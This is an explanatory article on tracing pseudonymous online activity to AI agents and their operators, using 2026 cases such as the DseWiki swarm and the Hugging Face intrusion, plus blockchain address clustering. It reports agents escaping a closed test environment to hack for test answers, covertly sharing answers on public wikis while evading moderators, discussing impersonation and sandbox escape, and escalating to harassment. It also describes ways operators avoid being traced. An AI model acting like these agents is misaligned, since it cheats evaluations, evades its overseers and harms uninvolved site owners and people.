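# Attributing pseudonymous online activity to autonomous AI agents and their operators

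## What does it take to trace an online act to an AI agent and its operator?

In computer security, attribution is the reasoned judgement that a given party is behind an observed act. Investigators now have to make that judgement about AI agents as well as people. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and a control loop, which let it carry out many-step tasks online, including reading web pages, sending messages, opening accounts, moving money and running code. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and holds the accounts it runs on. Most capable agents access their language model over the internet through a model provider, a company that hosts the model and logs each call against a customer account. Someone who receives an agent's messages, or whose systems it breaks into, normally sees a made-up name and a network address but cannot directly see the operator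 or the model provider.

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous agents. One sender signed as "Tenner" and claimed to be an instance of Claude, a model made by Anthropic. It said it had a rented server with full administrative rights, a wallet on the public blockchain Base containing $4.75, a metered budget for model calls, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. It also said its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human when someone sincerely asked. The email does not name the operator.

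If the email is accurate, that equipment left records with several parties:

| Who holds the record | What the record contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients of the email, and websites the agent tried to join | Text, times, account names, the sending network address | Who rents the server and who pays for the model |
| The company that rents out the server | A customer account, payments, network traffic | The model's prompts and answers, which normally travel encrypted |
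| The blockchain's public ledger | Every transfer into and out of the wallet, including the first $4.75 | Names |
| The model provider | Prompts, answers, times, the customer account | What the agent did with the answers |

Some of these records are easier to reach than the pseudonym suggests. The sender had created an email address without buying a domain, using a free service that turns any IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the network) into a hostname. Anyone could therefore read the server's IP address in the hostname. Receiving servers accepted six of the sender's seven messages. The last one failed because the receiving company required a reverse-DNS record, which maps an IP address back to a name, and only the owner of the address block can arrange one. That owner, or a hosting company that leases from it, has a customer record for the machine.

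Identity documents would have helped much less. The sender reported that identity verification never stopped it in twenty hours, because captchas and rules about network reputation or account age blocked it first. A job market for agents accepted a wallet key that the sender had generated thirty seconds earlier.

A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that the senders might be people pretending to be autonomous programs. Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing.

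### The five questions

The reader's doubt concerns only one of the things that people mean by attribution. Accounts of incidents often run five questions together:

1. Do these accounts share a controller? Accounts or wallet addresses that an investigator judges to have one controller form a cluster. If that controller presents them as independent people, they are Sybil accounts.
2. Is the controller a program?
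3. Which model or product is it? The usual evidence is a fingerprint, a pattern of technical or behavioural traits that sets one program or user apart from others.
4. Whose customer account pays for it?
5. Which person or organisation answers for it?

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) made a similar division before language models could act online. It distinguished attribution to a machine, to the person who presses the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible, and argued that the relevant type depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Agents complicate the second type because nobody presses the keys. A program, a model and a paying account take that person's place, and each may lead to somebody different.

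An investigator can answer one question firmly while the next stays open. Tenner claimed the email address, a Hacker News account that the site hid from other users, and a post on the forum network Lemmy that one site deleted because the account was less than seven days old. Few would dispute that the same controller was behind all three, but the author could still be human.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company judged that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish, but said, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents".

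In *LLMjacking evolved*, Michael Clark (2026) describes how his team at the security company Sysdig watched somebody develop an attack tool on an unprotected model server. Each request contained the tool's instructions, and the team could list at least seven models that the tool had requested by name. But there was no customer account to trace the requests to, because the server required no login and didn't bill its users.

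Clark tied four sessions on June 12 and 14, from four residential IP addresses in India, to one actor. The sessions used the same software pipeline and the same private practice targets. Functions that the developer had added in the last ninety minutes of June 12 were present from the first requests on June 14, which is hard to explain if strangers were running old copies of the tool. The evidence for a single controller is good, but Clark does not name one.

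A paying account can also lead to the wrong person. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that looked for exposed AI models to run on. Researchers at the security company Symantec caught it with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. Its operators avoided account bans and shifted the cost to a victim by sending the agent's work through a stranger's server or a stolen key, so an investigator who traced the payment would reach the victim.

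Investigators who can examine an attack's code may still learn little about who was behind it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described an operation that Google's analysts believe ran without a human at any stage. The analysts found the agent system, its scripts and data about French victims. Their evidence about who was responsible consisted of Russian-language comments in the code, including one about where to enter access keys, and they named no group or state. That caution seems right because, although the comments suggest a Russian-speaking developer, they could have been copied along with someone else's code or written by a language model asked to use Russian.

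### Why no single party holds the evidence

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty as an observability gap. The victim, or an authority acting for the victim, can observe the agent's behaviour and interact with it, but cannot see its model calls or the account behind them. The model provider can see the calls and the account, but not the outside events that prompted the calls or the actions that followed. A provider that receives a complaint about a fraudulent message therefore has no efficient way to find the responsible session among all those running at the time.

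After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched, but it could not identify an operator from the log. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had caused the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two disclosures as accounts of one intrusion "from opposite ends".

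In a later technical report, OpenAI described how the two companies connected their evidence. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff examined files from an account that the agents had used as a staging area on a third company's storage service, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the breach. It also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI software server.

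OpenAI's report treats the matching credentials as a sign that there may have been a single incident, and the matching hostname and storage account as further support. This weighting is sensible because the agents had collected many credentials that were already public, which a second thief could also have found. All three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence.

This case was also easy because OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so it was the responsible party and held the logs, and it cooperated. Even so, a week passed between the end of the intrusion on July 13 and the match on July 20. If a paying customer had run the agents, Hugging Face would first have had to find out which provider to ask. Chocron and colleagues propose shortening that search with a canary, which is distinctive content planted where an agent will read it, so that a model provider can look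 for it in its logs.

Their proposal covers only agents whose model calls reach such a provider. An operator can instead download a model's weights, its learned numerical parameters, and run the model on a private machine, which leaves no provider log. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* reports that a group aligned with Chinese interests avoided the trail that a commercial model leaves by running an open model inside its targets' own cloud accounts. Part of the operation that Otto described also used locally hosted models.

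A log may exist even when there is no provider log. When attackers use someone else's server, its owner can record every prompt, which is how Sysdig and Symantec read the full instructions of the tools they studied. Such records are uncommon. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models locally, and notes that an exposed server is by definition one its owner isn't watching.

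### What agents change

Human attackers also hide behind rented servers, stolen passwords and false names. Chocron and colleagues accept that people create the same attribution difficulty, and that agents are not inherently more anonymous, since they act through many of the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same records. They also accept that existing methods suffice for individual incidents, because investigators can combine platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal orders until they identify someone.

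They complain that each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. Part of their evidence is an analogy with reports of software flaws. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 of these in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. Nobody has yet measured a similar backlog for agent incidents, but individual cases suggest that agents can outpace investigators. The agent that Symantec caught had instructions for up to 100,000 actions without human approval. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries.

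Automated visitors are now common on the web. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports figures from the network company Cloudflare that put bots at 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026. The security firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year. Firms measure bot traffic differently and none can see the whole web, so the exact share is uncertain. But if the share is anywhere near that level, the fact that a visitor is a program is weak evidence that it is doing harm.

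Harm that no operator intended is a sharper break with the past. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find the answers to their test there. An investigator who reasoned from motive would have looked for a criminal group or government that wanted those datasets, when none was involved. Chocron and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work, then escalates to harassment. The operator in such a case has no reason to disguise the agent, which makes tracing easier. But the operator may not know that anything is wrong, so the victim's complaint has to reach the company before anyone stops the messages. Even then, who answers for the harm is partly a legal question that investigators cannot settle from logs alone.

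### How to measure a method's errors

Any method that answers one of the five questions will sometimes be wrong, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show what kinds of errors the method makes. Suppose one operator secretly uses an agent to run 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts. A detection method flags 59 accounts, of which 40 belong to the operator and 19 belong to innocent people.

- The base rate, meaning how common true cases are among all the cases searched, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
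- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of true cases that the method finds: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the method wrongly flags: 19 of 950, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct: 40 of 59, or about 68%.

Even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, almost a third of the flagged accounts are innocent, because innocent accounts outnumber the operator's by 19 to 1. The same method's precision falls further as the operator's share of accounts shrinks, which becomes a serious problem in searches across very large numbers of accounts.

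Real systems can have false-positive rates above 2%. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study of bot-detection systems that found "soft block" rates of 7 to 15% from misfires on real traffic. If the forum's method wrongly flagged 7% of innocent accounts, it would flag about 67 of them along with the operator's 40, so most of its accusations would be false.

A tester needs ground truth to calculate any of these figures, which is independent knowledge of who controlled each account. Investigators rarely have it. For example, nobody has confirmed that Clark's four sessions belonged to one person. The Hugging Face case is an exception, because the responsible company identified itself and compared its records with the victim's.

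## How were AI agents traced to their operators in 2026?

In September 2026, four researchers with no access to OpenAI's systems used public records to trace a swarm of AI agents to the company. A swarm is a group of agents that run at the same time and exchange messages. OpenAI acknowledged the agents a day later, making this one of the few cases where someone with internal records has confirmed an outsider's attribution.

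The agents had been posting on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only about 20 times in ten years. The four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their evidence on September 4 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had no tip-off, but began looking after the Hugging Face intrusion to see whether other agents had left traces on the open web. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of website such agents might be able to write to. Its answers included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, its answer included the software that DseWiki appears to run on.

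DseWiki was unusually easy to study. It keeps a public copy of every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of the pages a moderator had deleted. It also publishes the IP addresses of its visitors, including those who only read pages. Most websites keep those logs private.

The researchers first had to show that programs had written the posts, and the evidence for AI agents was strong. In Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story, they pointed to the superhuman speed of the edits and the posters' intense focus on technical questions of the kind that AI companies use to test models. By Willison's count, the wiki received about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, or 77 an hour on average. A simple script could post that fast, but it could not have written these messages, in which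 the posters called one another agents, passed on answers to timed questions, some with a limit of only 65 seconds, and warned each other when they noticed a moderator deleting pages.

### What pointed to OpenAI

About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", but anyone can choose such a name. The agents also sometimes gave false identities. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) mentions posts about impersonating the site's moderators. Agents can also misidentify their maker by mistake, since models from other companies have sometimes described themselves as ChatGPT after learning from text that ChatGPT wrote. The best argument for taking the names seriously is that someone using a hoax to embarrass OpenAI would have wanted people to see it, yet would have had to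 fill an inactive wiki with thousands of posts and then tell no one for more than two months.

The network addresses were harder to fake. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. The wiki had about 17,000 posts, so that is roughly 16,700. A program has to receive the server's replies to edit a web page, so it can't invent a return address, and these edits almost certainly passed through Azure machines. But Azure rents machines to many customers, and although Microsoft could match an address and a time to a customer account, the researchers could not. The high share from Azure makes it very unlikely that the edits came from a crowd of unrelated people at home. It is consistent with OpenAI being the operator, but it doesn't rule out other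 Azure customers.

TechSpot lists page requests from ChatGPT among the researchers' evidence. When somebody asks ChatGPT about a web page, OpenAI's servers can fetch the page under the label ChatGPT-User. Anyone can copy the label, so OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that its genuine requests come from. The requests to the wiki came from those addresses. An outsider would struggle to fake the addresses, but could easily trigger a genuine request by asking ChatGPT to open the page. So although the requests show that OpenAI's product read the wiki, they don't show that OpenAI ran the agents that wrote on it.

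Visits from OpenAI's own network are better evidence because ordinary ChatGPT users cannot produce them, and a hoaxer would have had to break into the network to do so. Addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs on June 21. SiliconANGLE describes them as San Francisco addresses browsing "the way a person would". On June 26, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the site, and that day accounts for 30% of the activity that the researchers ascribe to individuals at the company. The visits could still be innocent, because OpenAI staff may have gone to look after somebody told the company about odd accounts using its name.

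The agents stopped editing on June 22, one day after the first visit, which makes that explanation less likely. They had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. Staff at a company that did not control the agents could have read the wiki for weeks without affecting them. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably found the message board and intervened.

The timing is weaker evidence than it may seem. If OpenAI's staff had no connection with the agents and found the wiki on a random one of those 30 days, they would have had a 1 in 15 chance of arriving on the last day or the day before. The real chance of a coincidence may be higher, because the burst of posts that began on June 16 could have attracted attention just as a scheduled test was ending. A hoaxer watching the public logs could also have stopped on purpose when OpenAI's addresses appeared. The agents also did not stop completely,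 since they returned on July 1 and 2 and, according to Willison, wrote about a different topic.

A determined impostor could have produced the names, the Azure traffic, the ChatGPT requests and the timing of the stop, but not the visits from OpenAI's network. On their own, those visits prove only that OpenAI knew about the wiki. The case is persuasive because any other explanation has to account for all five signals, and an elaborate hoax that nobody announced is much less plausible than a company testing its own agents on a cloud service it already uses.

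TNW's *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026) fairly calls the evidence circumstantial and argues that the agents' behaviour raises confidence more than the names or the cloud service do. The behaviour rules out ordinary web scraping, but it is weak evidence of which company was responsible, because another company's agents might have shared answers in the same way if given a similar test. The visits followed by the stop are better evidence of that.

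### What OpenAI confirmed

Besides outside evidence, the September 4 Reuters story cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. OpenAI first responded that it could not comment on a report it had not seen. On September 5 it posted a statement about an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement in full. Ars Technica describes the researchers' attribution to OpenAI as an educated guess that the company then confirmed.

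That statement settles who was responsible for the swarm but leaves most other questions open. OpenAI did not list the sites, name the agents' model, or explain why the activity stopped. It also did not say when it learned of the wiki, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known for "weeks", while the wiki's logs show that somebody visited from OpenAI's network on June 21, 75 days before the report came out. Both can be true if the people who visited in June did not tell senior officials until later, but OpenAI has not said that this happened.

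OpenAI had also made a vaguer admission to a member of Congress, in a footnote quoted in a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. The footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them, so nobody could have connected it to a German wiki without already knowing about what happened there.

### How many posts, and how many agents?

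Published figures for the swarm differ, mostly because sources count different things. Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Reuters that they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts for DseWiki and 18,000 for all the sites in the researchers' report, including PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and a site about text editors. Ars Technica assigns all 18,000 to DseWiki, apparently by mistake. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) mentions "nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites", probably the same 18,000 rounded up. The best figures are about 17,000 on the wiki and 18,000 overall. Both are probably slightly low, because DseWiki does not save very short edits and the researchers could not recover some of the deleted pages.

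The number of agents is much less certain, and the public evidence doesn't support a count. The agents used more than 3,700 names, but an agent could take a new name for each post, and several agents could share one. *When 1,200 OpenAI Agents Escaped, They Didn’t Just Hack — They Coordinated* (Ellison, 2026) gives a figure of over 1,200 agents for DseWiki. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion counted 1,200 agents on a different message board, so Ellison may have confused the two incidents.

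### From one wiki to other sites

After the researchers published their data, other people could search for the same agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for signs of the swarm, such as odd names and reused phrases. He found new sites within hours. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites.

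Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters on September 9, compared the findings of six individuals or groups. The investigators had used three kinds of match:

- identical strings of data on DseWiki and another site at around the same time
- identical or similar usernames
- work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa

These matches vary in strength. Two strangers are unlikely to post the same long string on two neglected websites in the same week. They could more easily choose similar usernames, and any company that used the same test could have given its agents the same question. In some cases, the investigators could also trace the activity to Azure addresses.

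Dates also matter because after September 4 anyone could copy the swarm's names and phrases from the published data, so a new post that resembled the old ones would prove little. These investigators found activity from earlier in the year. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports nearly 30 edits between May and July on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about an Iowa cancer statistics task. An imitator at that time would have needed to know about a swarm that nobody had yet described in public.

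The investigators disagreed about the number of sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 that nobody had previously reported, and Von Arx's group counted 23. All those who spoke to Reuters put the total above ten. Some of the difference probably comes from how much evidence each investigator required, since many sites had only a handful of posts. The University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service the agents had allegedly used, said OpenAI later contacted it about "possible activity on our site", which supports at least one of the finds. OpenAI did not publicly confirm a list of sites.

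### How Transluce extended the trail

The nonprofit research lab Transluce tracked the swarm through another kind of public record, the results published by Urlquery, a security service that scans web addresses for its users and makes many of the scans public. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. The scans included attempts to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library on May 25 and 26, the statistics site Data USA on May 28, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on June 20 and 21. The researchers saw no sign that any attempt succeeded.

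They linked the attempts against Data USA and the Australian institute to the DseWiki swarm because of shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not link the University of New Mexico attempt to the swarm, even though all three attempts appeared in the same records and two of them fell within three days of each other.

Shared targets are the weakest of the three grounds, because any agent looking up American statistics may use Data USA, a public source. Unusual shared tactics are more telling, but two companies could run agents on the same model and see them arrive at the same tactics, so a match may show only that the agents share a model. Timing helps distinguish a shared operator from a shared model. From mid-April, thousands of the scans used one distinctive technique, and many of them sought data from the same sources as the wiki agents. This activity collapsed on June 22, the same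 day as the activity on DseWiki, so if the agents had separate operators, both would have had to stop that day.

Cable and colleagues write that they "directly link" the two attempts to the swarm. "Directly" is a strong word for an inference from patterns, because they had no account record or address that tied an individual scan to OpenAI. They are more careful in their timeline, which marks evidence as higher or moderate confidence. They trace agent activity back to at least March 6, when an agent tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and changed its approach each time it failed. They are less sure that the same agents made the November 2025 scans, which sought theme park statistics and Thai government data, because those attempts were simpler. The two grades have no probabilities, so a reader can rank the findings but can't work out how often a "higher confidence" finding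 would be wrong.

On September 23, the day Cable and colleagues published their findings, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The researchers say this likely overlaps with the incident they found. The acknowledgement strongly supports their link between the Australian attempt and OpenAI, but it does not test their link for Data USA or show who ran the agents in New Mexico or those active in November.

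OpenAI had already confirmed the DseWiki swarm when Transluce published. This matters because matching patterns can show that two sets of activity belong together, but identifying the operator takes other evidence. If the original attribution had been wrong, every site that investigators later matched to the wiki would have been misattributed too.

Website owners have also attributed agents to operators. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the foundation discovered this itself, not through OpenAI. Site owners can examine private server logs, which were not available to the volunteers who searched the public web.

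### Hugging Face and the missing half of the evidence

Hugging Face had far more detailed records of the intrusion into its systems than anybody had for DseWiki, but it could not name an operator until it and the other company matched their evidence.

The wiki agents were traced to their operator partly through visits from people who read their posts. The agents wrote in public under names that mentioned OpenAI, and people at OpenAI then read the posts from the company's own network. Hugging Face's logs recorded an intruder's actions but contained nothing comparable to those visits.

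OpenAI had earlier chances to notice its involvement. According to the timeline on collusion.wiki, a security alert at the company flagged unusual network activity on June 27. Staff traced it to evaluations and decided they did not need to stop the run. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face between July 9 and 13, but OpenAI did not make the connection until July 20. An operator can therefore have the logs that would identify its agents without knowing there is anything to identify.

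OpenAI ran both swarms, but the researchers who found the wiki posts believe they were probably distinct, and OpenAI's spokesperson said the two incidents were unrelated. One reason, according to Nolan, is that the wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out of a closed test environment. Of the five questions, the one about who is responsible has the same answer for both swarms, but they may be separate clusters, so an investigator who merged them could name the right company and still misdescribe the events.

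### Criminal operators and their mistakes

OpenAI is a known company that answers questions from reporters and legislators. Criminal operators seldom confirm anything, so investigators depend more on the traces these operators leave. The security company SOCRadar tied a campaign called BabidiGhost to a single operator, whose exposed server helped reveal the campaign.

An attacker's exposed server can be excellent evidence that separate attacks are connected, because it may hold tools, instructions and records for many targets, while victims normally see only the attack on themselves. But several criminals can share a server, or one can rent it to others, so to name an attacker, an investigator needs something that belongs to a particular person, such as a payment or a login from a home connection. Even that can mislead if the attacker stole it, as with the hijacked accounts that Symantec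 described.

Acronis likewise judged that one operator was behind the 12 agents in the BOSSAI campaign. That judgment can be correct even if nobody ever learns the operator's legal name. It is harder to check than the attribution of DseWiki, where OpenAI could compare the researchers' findings with its own records and say whether they were right. If several people ran the BOSSAI campaign, they would have little reason to correct Acronis.

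### What would be known without a mistake or a confirmation?

Axios reported that volunteers had not yet traced the agents on most of the lesser-known sites they found in September to any company, because they could read the agents' posts but could not see who was running them. They could often say that a program had probably written the posts, and sometimes that it belonged to the swarm that had posted on DseWiki.

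Without the names and the visits from OpenAI's network, the researchers would still have had thousands of messages on DseWiki from agents working on timed research questions, almost all sent from Azure. They could reasonably have suspected an AI developer testing its models, and OpenAI would have been an obvious candidate after the Hugging Face intrusion, but they could not have ruled out another Azure customer. Microsoft might have been able to, but only by searching its customer records, which outsiders cannot do without its cooperation or a court order.

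An operator would not need much skill to remove those clues. The wiki agents had a reason to be recognisable, since it helped other agents from the same test find their posts, and OpenAI's staff had no evident reason to hide their visits. A careful criminal could give each agent an ordinary name, rent machines from several cloud companies and never visit the site from an address that could be traced to him. Most of the successful attributions in 2026 involved operators who took none of these precautions. Nobody knows how many other operators did, so these cases cannot show what share of agents investigators can trace.

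## How do blockchain investigators link many wallets to one owner?

An operator who gives every agent an ordinary name and rents machines from several companies still has to pay those companies. If the operator pays in cryptocurrency, the payments are recorded on a blockchain's public ledger. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues explained in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013) that anyone can watch bitcoins move on the ledger, even though it doesn't identify their owners.

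The ledger identifies users only by address, and one person can create thousands of addresses at no cost. Investigators therefore start by working out which addresses belong to the same owner, a step called address clustering.

### Inputs, outputs and change

Bitcoin records outputs rather than account balances. Each output is an amount of bitcoin locked to an address. To spend an output, someone must sign with the address's private key, a secret number that the owner's wallet software stores. A transaction takes one or more existing outputs as its inputs, spends them in full, and creates new outputs. If the inputs total more than the payment and the network's fee, the wallet sends the remainder back to its owner as change, usually at a new address.

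Two classic clustering rules follow from this design. The co-spend rule assigns all the input addresses of a transaction to one owner, because somebody had to sign for each of them. The change rule assigns the change output to that owner too, but it is harder to apply because the ledger does not mark which output is the change.

Suppose an investigator finds these three transactions, each with a fee of 0.0001 bitcoin:

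| Transaction | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.6, B 0.5 | C 1.0, D 0.0999 |
| 2 | D 0.0999, E 0.3 | F 0.35, G 0.0498 |
| 3 | A 0.2, E 0.1 | H 0.2999 |

In transaction 1, the co-spend rule links A and B. One of the outputs is probably change. A or B alone could have covered a payment of 0.0999 to D, so the payment was probably the 1.0 to C, which would mean D belongs to the spender. The cluster is now A, B and D.

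In transaction 2, the co-spend rule links E to D and so adds E to the cluster. The same reasoning about amounts points to G as the change address. The investigator now has five addresses, A, B, D, E and G, but the link between the two transactions depends entirely on the guess about D.

Transaction 3 supports that guess. Somebody had paid A and E again, and the owner spent both amounts together, so the co-spend rule links A to E directly. The link to G still depends on the change rule alone. If H is a deposit address at a cryptocurrency exchange, the investigator can ask the exchange, usually with a court order, whose account received the money.

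The third transaction helped only because the owner reused two old addresses. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, studied Bitcoin's first seven years to learn why the co-spend rule works so well, and measured address reuse and cluster merging. The rule could not link the addresses of an owner who never reused an address and never combined inputs, but most people let their wallet software make those choices.

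### How a CoinJoin merges strangers

Strangers can build a transaction together without sharing private keys, because each person can sign for their own input. The usual argument for the co-spend rule, that strangers would not share keys, therefore doesn't rule out joint transactions. When people build a transaction this way for privacy, it is called a CoinJoin.

Suppose the owner of the five addresses puts G into a CoinJoin with K and M, which belong to two strangers. Each person receives a new output of exactly 0.04 bitcoin, plus some change, so an outsider can't tell whose 0.04 is whose. The co-spend rule wrongly assigns G, K and M to one owner. If K came from a cluster of 500 addresses and M from one of 2,000, the investigator now has a single cluster of 2,505 addresses belonging to three people.

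Clustering software can recognise many CoinJoins by their equal outputs and leave them out. PayJoins, in which the person receiving a payment also contributes an input, are harder to recognise because they can look like ordinary purchases.

The co-spend rule can also mislead investigators about ownership even when it is right about control. An exchange that holds coins for its customers signs transactions with its own keys, so the rule correctly finds one controller for coins that may belong to thousands of people.

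### How often are the rules wrong?

Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated the change rule's errors by replaying the ledger in order. They labelled an address as change if it was the transaction's only output address that had never appeared before. They counted the label as an error if the address later received another payment, since wallets normally use a change address only once.

"A Fistful of Bitcoins" first estimated that 13% of its change-address labels were wrong, counting a label as an error if the address later received another payment. Many of these apparent errors came from a gambling site, Satoshi Dice, which paid winnings back to the address that had placed the bet, so a second payment did not mean that the label was wrong. Allowing for this reduced the estimate to 1%. Waiting a day before labelling an address reduced it to 0.28%, and waiting a week reduced it to 0.17%. The remaining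 errors still joined the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road into one enormous cluster, so the researchers had to add more exclusions.

They called these figures false-positive rates, but the figures measure the share of labels that were wrong, so a rate of 0.17% means a precision of 99.83%. The figures are probably too low, because the test detects a mistake only if the address receives money again. If the software labelled a shop's new address as the customer's change address and the shop never used it again, the test would miss the mistake.

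*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested individual clues on transactions whose change output was known from the blockchain itself. The first two columns of figures below come from that test. The third assumes that each transaction has one payment output and one change output, so the two kinds are equally common.

| Clue that an output is change | Change outputs found | Payments mistaken for change | Share of labels that are wrong |
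|---|---|---|---|
| The other output is a round amount, ending in at least two zeros | 46.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| The transaction that later spends it has the same locktime setting, a technical field that varies between wallet programs | 30.7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| It is smaller than every input | 30.6% | 2.6% | 8% |
| The transaction that later spends it has the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 31% |

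The three-transaction example uses the third clue, which would be wrong about once in every 13 labels. Each clue finds less than half of the change outputs, so investigators have an incentive to combine them. If they accept a label from any one clue, they will find more change outputs but also include the weakest clue's errors. Requiring several clues to agree reduces errors but finds fewer change outputs.

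Other researchers trained a machine-learning model to classify whole clusters produced by the co-spend rule as genuine or not, and it was right for 89% of the clusters whose status they knew. That is accurate enough to choose which clusters an analyst should check by hand, but it would be poor evidence against a named person. The same team also followed peel chains, in which an owner makes a series of payments from one large sum and each payment's change funds the next. If a chain keeps returning to the same cluster, that cluster is more likely to be genuine.

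Few independent records show which addresses share an owner. *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023) reports that several studies used labels from the website WalletExplorer as ground truth. WalletExplorer itself groups addresses with the co-spend rule, so a method that uses the same rule will tend to match its labels even where the rule is wrong. The 2023 study had no ground truth for its own new rules, which it applied to transactions that the network had not yet confirmed. It checked them on three labelled cases, too few to estimate an error rate, and otherwise argued that strict conditions made them accurate.

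### What replaces the two rules on Ethereum

Neither rule works on Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, or on the many networks that copy its design. An Ethereum account has a balance, like a bank account. Each ordinary payment comes from one account and leaves the rest of the money there, so there are no combined inputs or change.

Investigators look for a common source of funds. A new Ethereum account normally can't send anything until someone sends it ether, the network's currency, to pay transaction fees. An owner with a hundred accounts may fund them all from the same place. Shared funding is good evidence of a common owner if the ether came from a private wallet, but nearly useless if it came from an exchange's main wallet, which sends money to huge numbers of unrelated customers.

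Investigators can also use deposits to exchanges to link wallets. Many exchanges give each customer a personal deposit address and later move the money to a central wallet. Two accounts that pay into the same deposit address are probably paying the same customer, though friends sometimes share an exchange account. Accounts that only have payments to the central wallet in common may be unrelated.

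Investigators also compare what accounts do. A program that controls 50 accounts may make them all swap the same tokens in the same order on the same day. But people who follow the same online tutorial can leave a similar pattern, so shared behaviour is stronger evidence of a single owner if outsiders could not have copied it. The Defiant's *LayerZero Tells Sybil Farmers to Out Themselves or Face Airdrop Exclusion* mentions a group of 21,877 wallets accused of farming rewards on the network ZkSync Era. The wallets used a private exchange to trade with one another in a token whose code was not public, which strangers could hardly have copied.

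### Arbitrum's hunt for wallet farms

Token giveaways, known as airdrops, have given investigators a reason to use these signals on millions of accounts at once. A new network rewards its early users by sending free tokens to their wallets. Wallets don't identify their owners, so someone who opens 100 of them may collect 100 rewards. Such wallets are called Sybil accounts, and their owners are often called farmers.

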